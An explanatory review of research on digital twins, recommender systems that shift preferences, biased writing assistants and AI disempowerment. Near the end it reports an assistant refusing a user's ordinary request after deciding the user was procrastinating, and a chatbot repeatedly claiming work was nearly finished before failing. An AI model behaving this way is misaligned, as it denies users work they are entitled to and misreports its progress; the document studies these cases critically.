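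The twins picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the source of the much-quoted claim that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Twins that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 on the same measure.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues reran the study on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported a baseline that always gives the most common answer, regardless of the individual. The baseline was right 59.3% of the time, demographic twins 60.4%, interview twins 69.4%, and twins with both the interview and the participant's answers to other surveys 72.8%. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. On the 2024 ratio, the baseline would score about 0.75. An interview closes half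 of the gap between the baseline and the participants' own consistency, and adding the surveys closes two thirds. Part of the gain comes from looking up answers, since participants stated them outright in the interviews for about one question in ten.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 people had each answered over 500 questions, and invited those people back for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each person's digital twin took the same studies. Accuracy was measured by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

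| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks, because random answers score 0.629. Adding hundreds of extra answers to demographics improved accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The extra answers did raise the correlation to 0.2, which Peng and colleagues still call modest.

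The two measures can give different results. Peng and colleagues imagine two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both people, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the twins with the full record show which person feels less in control.

A correlation also depends on what is being compared. In 2024 Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues note that these were calculated across questions for each participant. A model can do well on that measure without any information about the participant, because almost everyone prefers holidays to dental work, for example. Peng and colleagues instead took one question at a time and checked whether the people who scored high had twins that scored high. Similarly, the 0.69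 for films mixes differences between members with differences between films, so comparing it with the 0.2 for twins does not show that people know themselves three times as well as twins do.

The twins' mistakes also had a pattern. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average those answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins made more rational choices than the people they imitated, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, and under-reported how much those people used Netflix and TikTok. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

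Better models may not be enough to fix this. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, but when they tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none raised the average correlation above 0.232. The 2026 results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. In a subsample of 200 people, twins based on interviews and surveys matched the person's answer 73% of the time and a generic model's answer 64% of the time, so they leaned towards the individual. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the questions they asked. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions covers many of the same topics as a social survey, whereas the 19 new studies often asked about things the record had little bearing on.

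Park and colleagues found a similar limit when participants made choices with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much information they were given. That is about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everyone, which was 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves better than they capture how people act when something is at stake.

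How people act also depends on whom they are dealing with. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) studied language models that predict users' decisions in conversations with AI agents, and found that users cooperated more with some agent personalities than with others. It therefore warns against inferring a stable disposition from a single game. Adding users' personality scores to the prompt reduced one of the model's biases by only about a quarter.

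### Right on average, wrong about the person

Suppose four people rate a policy 1, 2, 4 and 5, and their twins answer 5, 4, 2 and 1. Both sets average 3 and have the same spread, so a pollster would be satisfied, but every twin gets its owner's rating wrong. Now suppose the twins answer 2, 3, 5 and 6. Their average is too high, but comparing a few of their answers with the real ones would show that they are off by one point, and subtracting that point would make every prediction correct.

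*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and applies it to 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 project. The digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. The researchers suspected that the test was unfair because many of the tasks had no obvious connection with the information the twins were given about the people they represented. So they added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where party membership bears directly on the answer. Newer models and fuller records improved some of the results, but they did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to ask.

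For some purposes, group averages are enough. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system built without interviews or individual records. It gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting an answer that doesn't change between groups as half right. That might be what a health ministry needs to plan a campaign. But an assistant that answers one person's mail needs to know how she differs from people like her, and a good score on group averages isn't evidence that it does.

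### What accuracy can show

Even a film rating is an imperfect target for prediction. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart, they gave the same number of stars only 49% of the time. But people rate a film after they have seen it, and the repeat ratings show how much of a forecaster's error may be noise. Survey answers are a similar target over a shorter period. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that the 85% figure for interview twins measures agreement between recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, and does not follow anyone over a longer time. The figure doesn't show whether a twin built today from the mail of the woman with the job offer would still fit her after three years in another city.

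Her decision is an even worse target. Suppose that on Monday she leans towards staying, and two weeks later towards going. A retest would count the change as inconsistency and discount the twin's failure to predict it, although she may have changed her mind because she thought the matter over. Once she has decided, the forecast can be compared with her decision, but if she saw the forecast beforehand, it may have swayed her, as the drafted letter could. Chen and colleagues could rule out such influence for some films because the members had rated them years before the forecast, but there is no earlier answer for a decision she has never faced.

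After a year in the new job, she could test a forecast of her enjoyment by saying how much she likes the work. Gilbert's experiments suggest that someone who had made a similar move could help her make such a forecast. But she could no longer rate the job she gave up, whereas a MovieLens member can watch both films. Even a correct forecast that she would enjoy the new work more would not settle how much her enjoyment should count against her partner's wish to stay.

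## Why are recommender systems said to replace choice with prediction?

Commercial recommenders learn people's tastes mostly from their behaviour, whereas MovieLens, which earns nothing from the films its members watch, learns from ratings they give on purpose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, give the example of Twitter, which in April 2023 ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for two minutes. The system predicts what a user will respond to, shows it to her, and bases its next prediction on her response, without her ever saying what she came for.

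Critics say that recommender systems replace choice with prediction. Defenders can answer that users still choose whom to follow, what to click and when to leave. Who is right depends largely on what clicks show about users' wants, and on whether the system changes those wants while serving them.

### What a click shows

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will move the bowl out of reach. If it were a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without much thought.

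One model divides a user into two selves. She sees a stream of posts or videos, one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. An item is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. For every item, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform, knowing how easily she gets drawn in.

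items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit she wants. The second covers the part where she has had enough but keeps going. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that her interest lasts for five items on average. The formulas then give these results:

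| What the platform serves | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Content that is not moreish (p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Content that interests her for longer (p = 0, q = 0.875) | 8 | 8 |
| Moreish content (p = 0.75, q = 0.8) | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish content (p = 5/6, q = 0.8) | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish content (p = 0.9, q = 0.8) | 0, she stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only visit length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit. This would explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

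Moreish content can also be better. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 2.8 as p approaches 1. The value of a visit then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Longer visits are therefore a good sign until p reaches 0.5 and a bad sign after that.

In this model, the platform's only goal is its users' happiness. Advertising revenue may make the problem worse, but the platform would make the same mistake without it, because it infers what users want from their behaviour. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the user's behalf would also make this mistake if its only data were her clicks.

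The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say every inference needs, and someone could dispute it. A woman who meant to read the news but watched an hour of cooking videos may regret the hour, or may decide that she needed a rest. The model also doesn't show how much of the time people spend on a real platform is unwanted, so somebody has to ask users to find out.

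### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected, and hid from view, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

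Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Among political tweets, they preferred the ones from the chronological feed, by 0.18. The political tweets that the ranking picked expressed more anger in readers' judgement, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers themselves angrier, by 0.37. The ranking's tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents.

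Twitter can partly defend its engagement ranking on overall satisfaction, because people rated its selection slightly higher on average. Twitter's own experiments had also shown that the ranking keeps people on the site for longer. But a gain of 0.06 is tiny for a system built to find what people want, and on the subject that most worries critics, the ranking did worse than a simple list of recent tweets.

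A platform could instead rank by stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking each person's ten favourites from the roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and most of the hostility it removed was aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Even when people reflect on what they want to read, they may still prefer tweets that confirm their views.

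Research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of content from a user's own group. Perhaps people favour their own party deliberately but their own race or religion more by reflex. The Twitter simulation also had very few tweets to choose from, and about half of them came from the engagement ranking, so polite posts by political opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally liked tweets in favour of those without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

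### When a displayed prediction moves the answer

Both feeds in the Twitter study treat a person's wants as fixed and measurable, whether well or badly, but a prediction may also change them. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested this by asking people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction gave ratings close to their earlier ones. When the system showed a predicted rating, new ratings moved towards it.

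Someone rating a film from memory may rely on the recommender's displayed rating because they have forgotten how much they liked the film. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports laboratory experiments that ruled out this explanation by having people rate a television programme immediately after watching it. The displayed rating still influenced theirs. The effect was weaker when people had reason to think the recommender unreliable, so they were not just repeating the number they saw. In a third experiment, with jokes, the researchers varied how far the displayed rating was from the recommender's real prediction, and the influence grew in proportion to that distance.

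It's less clear whether people enjoyed the programme more or only gave it a higher number. Adomavicius and colleagues later compared ways of displaying a prediction in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*. Graphical displays biased people's ratings less than numbers did, though no design eliminated the bias. Part of the bias came from showing the prediction on the same scale that people used for their ratings. That part seems to reflect how people fill in a form, since showing a prediction as a picture instead of a number shouldn't change how funny a joke was.

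Either way, the recommender learns from ratings it has already influenced, so those ratings will confirm its predictions more often than they should. Chen and colleagues found little sign of this in their MovieLens study, where members' forecasts matched the displayed prediction only slightly more often than chance. But they studied the site's ordinary predictions, whereas the laboratory researchers deliberately displayed false ones.

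A targeted advert can also change how a person sees herself. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied adverts that people believed a company had chosen for them because of their online behaviour. People treated such an advert as a label. Someone shown an advert for an environmentally friendly product, for instance, could conclude that she seemed to care about the environment, and adjust her view of herself to match. The new self-image then affected what people intended to buy. Lanier predicted something similar in the 1990s, when he wrote that people would drift towards the categories in their own profiles. In the experiments, the effect appeared only when the label was plausibly connected to something the person had done. An advert could strengthen a leaning, but the results don't suggest that it could create one.

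### Recommendations as information

Changing what someone wants can be acceptable. A friend who recommends a film does this, usually by giving the listener information. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a field experiment on MovieLens to find out how much of a recommender's influence comes from informing people.

The researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted each member would like best and went down the list in groups of three. From each group, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one to appear only in a survey, and one to be left alone. The survey showed a film's title and poster and asked the member how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. This brought the film to the member's attention without revealing the site's prediction. The main analysis followed 1,006 members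 for up to about seven months.

In the groups shown films in a survey or a recommendation, members watched 1.2% of the films that appeared in neither. Including a film in the survey raised that rate by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the rate by a further 1.8 points. Reminding people that a film exists therefore accounts for little of a recommender's effect. Recommending a film also made members more likely to open the page with its trailer, synopsis and cast, by 4.5 points from a base of 1.2%, while the survey alone had no effect on this.

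Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work in large part by informing people. The site's members were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. A recommendation made uncertain members surer and brought their expectations closer to the site's prediction. This is the best reply to the charge that recommenders replace choice, because a member who sees a recommendation, reads about the film and then decides has done more of her own thinking than one who never heard of it.

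The measured changes in belief were small, though. Averaged over all members, recommendations had no detectable effect on expectations or certainty. Even for the most uncertain members, the estimates imply that expectations moved only about a twentieth of a star closer to the prediction. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers could measure it only for films that a member still hadn't watched, and a recommendation that changed someone's mind would often have led them to watch the film. But some of the 1.8 points may come from convenience, because recommended films also appeared on the home page, one click from the trailer, while the survey had no links.

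MovieLens is also an unusually favourable case because it doesn't sell or stream films, so it has no reason to recommend one that a member won't enjoy. Its predictions may be wrong, but they are meant to inform members.

### What a system gains by changing its users

A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can benefit from changing what people want. Older recommenders were mostly *myopic*, picking whatever the user was most likely to engage with now, but companies have increasingly used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because the platform has more content to match them or because people with strong tastes click more reliably. A system that plans ahead can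 therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. Nobody has to design it to do this, because the training rewards whatever raises engagement.

A *preference shift* is a change in what someone wants that is caused by the system that predicts or serves their wants. Carroll and colleagues propose that a company should estimate these shifts before it releases a new recommender:

1. Collect records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose.
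2. Train a model to infer each person's current preferences from their history. Preferences are not in the records, so the researchers assume a noisy-choice rule, like the one used in inverse reinforcement learning, and train the model to find preferences that would make the observed choices likely.
3. Let the new recommender choose what to show a simulated user, use the model to simulate the user's choice, add this to the history, and infer the preferences again.
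4. Repeat this many times to see where the new recommender would take people's preferences.

A forecast of preference shifts doesn't show which ones are bad. Carroll and colleagues name two reference points that they consider fairly safe, rather than defining a bad shift. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what they call the *natural preference shift*, the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her random items. They score the items she chose under the new recommender by her current preferences and by each reference point. A penalised recommender must do well on all three scores.

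They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the scores when the recommenders trained directly on those users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

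The long-term recommender scored best on the usual measure. But its users came to choose items that would have had no value to them at the start, and negative value under the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. It pushed almost all of them towards the same tastes. The myopic recommender did this too, though less strongly, so myopic training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

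The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, a large loss for a company that sells advertising. In practice, the company would also have to rely on a model of its users instead of their true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used such a model, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one. However, the model made the unpenalised one look much safer than it was, with a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

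The simulation shows what a long-term recommender does when it can gain from shifting users' preferences, but it doesn't show that real platforms have this incentive. Carroll and colleagues say they built it in by making simulated users more predictable when they held certain preferences, and by having them adopt new preferences partly for convenience. They add that real people's tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, which may take far more data to model.

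### Shifts that people welcome

The choice of reference points faces a deeper objection. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people are often glad when their tastes change. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. Suppose a recipe site gradually won him over. That would count as a harmful shift when measured against his initial preferences, and perhaps also against the effect of random recipes, which might never have won him over. Penalising the shift would discourage the site from doing what he wanted.

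A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes a programme but would rather not, and their viewing record could be identical to that of someone who is happy to like it. Ashton and Franklin argue that no causal analysis of the recommender can separate welcome shifts in preference from unwelcome ones, because that depends on what the user thinks of them. People also care how their preferences change. A man might be pleased to acquire a taste for mushrooms by cooking with them, but object if he found that a supermarket had paid a website to influence his tastes.

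They suggest that a recommender should ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show the user what it has inferred about her tastes. If it has inferred that she enjoys 1970s musicals, she can confirm this or explain that she was only watching with her mother.

Carroll and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They describe their reference points as cautious stand-ins, and they say that nobody should want a system that keeps people's preferences fixed. But asking people is hard. MovieLens members ignored almost all of the prompts on their homepage, and those prompts only asked about films. To ask for consent to a change of taste, a system must also predict the change, which so far has worked only in simulations. And some people won't have an answer. A listener who has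 never heard free jazz, for example, can hardly say whether she wants to come to love it.

Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender that obeys meta-preferences could gain by changing those instead of ordinary preferences. Meta-preferences seem more stable, since seeing a fast-food restaurant may make someone want a burger without making them care less about their health. But it is unknown how easily a recommender could change them.

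### What happens on real platforms

Field studies have given little support to some well-known fears about recommenders. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so many of them had gone looking for such videos. Many people had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers to extremist videos step by step. On MovieLens, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that members saw a slightly narrower range of films over time, but the narrowing was smaller among members who followed the recommendations than among those who didn't.

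The largest null result comes from Facebook and Instagram, where Guess and colleagues (2023) found that the platforms' ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, in which people felt worse about their opponents after reading tweets chosen by the engagement ranking. Those reactions may fade, since the audit asked people about each tweet straight after they had read it. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds also can't detect effects on everybody. For example, if writers have learned that angry posts get attention, the chronological feed will be full of angry posts too.

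More recent experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Increasing or reducing how much hostile political content people saw changed their feelings towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the order of a feed can matter, although the researchers specifically targeted hostile content, which switching an algorithm on or off does not do.

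Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. Switching it off had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. Neither change altered people's party affiliation or their hostility to the other side.

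This helps explain why switching an algorithm off may show so little, and it weakens the defence that users choose whom to follow. Milli and colleagues had warned that their chronological feed might not be a clean comparison, because the ranking could have influenced which accounts people followed, and on X it did. The experiment can't show whether those users now wanted different things or had just discovered accounts they would always have liked.

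All of these political studies measured attitudes and behaviour over weeks or months, but the idea that recommenders make people more predictable concerns tastes in general, over years. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) tested this idea with Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It used *barrier-to-exit*, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019, which estimates how much a person has to do before a system could notice that their taste has changed.

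The measure starts with a score for a reader's interest in a category of books during each period, which is the sum of their ratings, each weighted by how well the book fits the category. The reader's normal range is their recent average score plus or minus two standard deviations. When their score goes from above this range to below it, they have lost interest, and the barrier-to-exit is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's normal range for thrillers is 4 to 12 and her scores are 14, 9, 8, 6 and 3, her barrier is 9 + 8 + 6 = 23. If her scores were 14, 7 and 3, it would be 7.

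Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades, after allowing for how many ratings people gave. That fits the theory, but he does not call it a "smoking gun", and his caution is justified. The analysis covers only about 50,000 of some 15 million people in the data, because most customers rate too few books or never show such a change. Amazon's recommender relies heavily on purchases and browsing, which the public ratings leave out, so someone may have stopped buying thrillers long before her reviews showed it. The study also had no comparison group without a recommender, so the trend could have come from changes in who writes reviews or how Amazon sorts its books.

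There is good evidence that ranking affects what people see and do, and some evidence that it affects what they think. The claim that commercial recommenders have made their users' tastes more predictable still rests mainly on theory and simulation.

### Selling inferred intentions

Social media platforms use their predictions to hold people's attention, which they sell to advertisers. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Beware the Intention Economy*, argue that AI assistants could create an *intention economy*, a market in which companies buy and sell signals of what people intend to do, and that these signals would be more valuable than attention.

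The writer Doc Searls had earlier used the phrase "intention economy" for a market he hoped for. Customers would announce what they wanted to buy and sellers would compete to supply it, so people would no longer have to put up with advertising based on guesses. Chaudhary and Penn fear that companies will infer people's intentions instead. People tell an assistant much more than they reveal by clicking, including their reasons, doubts and moods. An assistant could also ask follow-up questions, flatter the user or suggest a purchase at a well-chosen moment, and so help create the intention that its maker had sold.

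A recommender might notice that the woman with the job offer has looked at flats in another city. Her assistant could infer that she is close to accepting, that her partner has doubts, and that she has to reply by Friday. A recruiter, a letting agent and a removal firm would all pay for that information, and all three would profit if she accepted. Search engines already sell advertising against queries such as "removal firms near me", but a person who types that has usually decided to move. The assistant's inferences could be sold while she was still deciding, and the buyers would have a reason to hurry her.

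This is a forecast, which Chaudhary and Penn base on what technology executives have said about their plans and on what language models can do. They don't document a working market of this kind. The experiments on ratings and adverts make some influence plausible, but they involved films, jokes and products. It is not yet known whether an assistant could sway a decision as large as a move to another city, or whether enough users would keep confiding in one that sold what they told it.

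## What happens when AI assistants supply people's words and decisions?

Unlike a recommender, which suggests films or posts to look at, a writing assistant suggests sentences for people to send under their own names. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). The drafted acceptance letter is an extreme case of such help. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as someone types, is a milder form whose effects researchers have tested in experiments.

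### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran an early test, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). They gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a question. The texts people wrote with it leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards.

Some of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) and published in Science Advances in March 2026. People wrote about public questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons, using an autocomplete tool set up to favour one side. Again, both their texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the AI's position, and most people did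 not notice the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that people's attitudes still shifted when researchers told them the AI suggestions were biased, whether before or after they wrote. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people using the tool in effect write the biased view themselves, and writing something can change what a person believes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text.

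*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation, though its evidence is not strictly causal. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Suppose the woman with the job offer starts a letter to her partner, and her assistant suggests four true reasons to move. She may agree with every one and never think of a reason to stay. A warning about bias may not help her much, because she will find nothing false when she checks the suggestions.

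These experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts. They also used deliberately slanted assistants. Ordinary assistants may instead make people's writing more alike, and Anderson and colleagues (2024) and Padmakumar and He (2024) found that AI help can have this effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) regard such sameness as a possible sign that people's words no longer express their own values, and they looked for other signs in real conversations.

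### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues studied how people use Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit his job. Claude might mislead him about his suitability for other work, lead him to put salary above the creative work he cares about more, or draft a cover letter that he sends unchanged even though it leaves out his real motives.

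A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment possible. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. This control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor serves her well.

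The analysis covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. It also rated *amplifying factors* such as emotional attachment to the assistant or a crisis in the user's life.
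3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
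| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates received most of the attention, but the levels mean different things in each row. Beliefs count as severe when the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information. Actions count as severe only when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life, which a single conversation will rarely show. If the woman with the job offer asked Claude what to do and sent the letter it wrote, her conversation would probably rate as moderate, so 1 in 113 is the more relevant figure for decisions like hers.

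None of these numbers measures how many people came to harm. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* reported that one conversation in 1,300 "led to reality distortion", but that figure comes from rating what the assistant wrote, which the user may not have believed. In a separate count of actual harm, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). In the second group, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant.

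Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% according to the paper and about 9.5% in Anthropic's published chart. The rate for software development, which accounts for about 40% of use, was below 1%. In the personal conversations, users usually took an active part by asking for verdicts and scripts, and they mostly accepted what they got.

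Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models to rate the conversations. When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model's "moderate" counts as agreeing with a person's "severe". The figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Outsiders can't check the conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own assistants.

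The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed. So asking people what they like, which Milli and colleagues tried as an alternative to counting clicks, can also mislead a company if it asks too early.

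This matters because companies train assistants partly on such judgements. A *preference model* predicts which reply people would prefer, and its scores guide the training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so the model's scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

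Their definition of disempowerment leaves out cases where an assistant's accurate guess replaces a person's own judgement. If the woman would have accepted the job anyway, sending the assistant's letter without thinking fits her values, so she does not count as disempowered. The measure of disempowerment potential would still include her case, because it covers delegated decisions whether or not the result suits the person.

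### Users who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), daily chatbot users most often reported feeling better able to shape their own lives. The study covered 51 users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices.

The researchers sorted these gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions. For example, a father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using a chatbot, he felt able to question clinicians and judge whether they were competent.

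Users who felt such gains put up with serious errors. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her to leave a religious cult. Users could still be wary of relying on AI. Travis, who used it for data analysis, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

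The study relies on how people said they felt, and all of them had chosen to use chatbots daily, so it would have missed anyone who had tried one and given up. Four of the nine authors work at Google, which makes its own chatbot. Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that feeling more capable may not bring lasting ability or power.

Their findings may still describe some of the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues measured. One participant credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. If her chatbot told her outright to leave him, Anthropic's rating scheme might flag the conversation, while she remembers it as the moment she took control. Both assessments could be right, since advice can replace someone's judgement about one relationship and still leave her freer afterwards.

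The people who felt the largest gains had unstable lives, with little money or support, and they used chatbots for more sensitive matters. In the Claude data, disempowerment potential was also more common among users in crisis. The two studies measured different things in different people, but together they suggest that an assistant may have the largest effects, good or bad, on people who have few others to ask.

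### When the assistant holds on to an earlier decision

An assistant that remembers its user can also resist when the user changes their mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override a current instruction without the user's authorisation. Yang first collected public complaints. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, concluded that the user was procrastinating, and refused.

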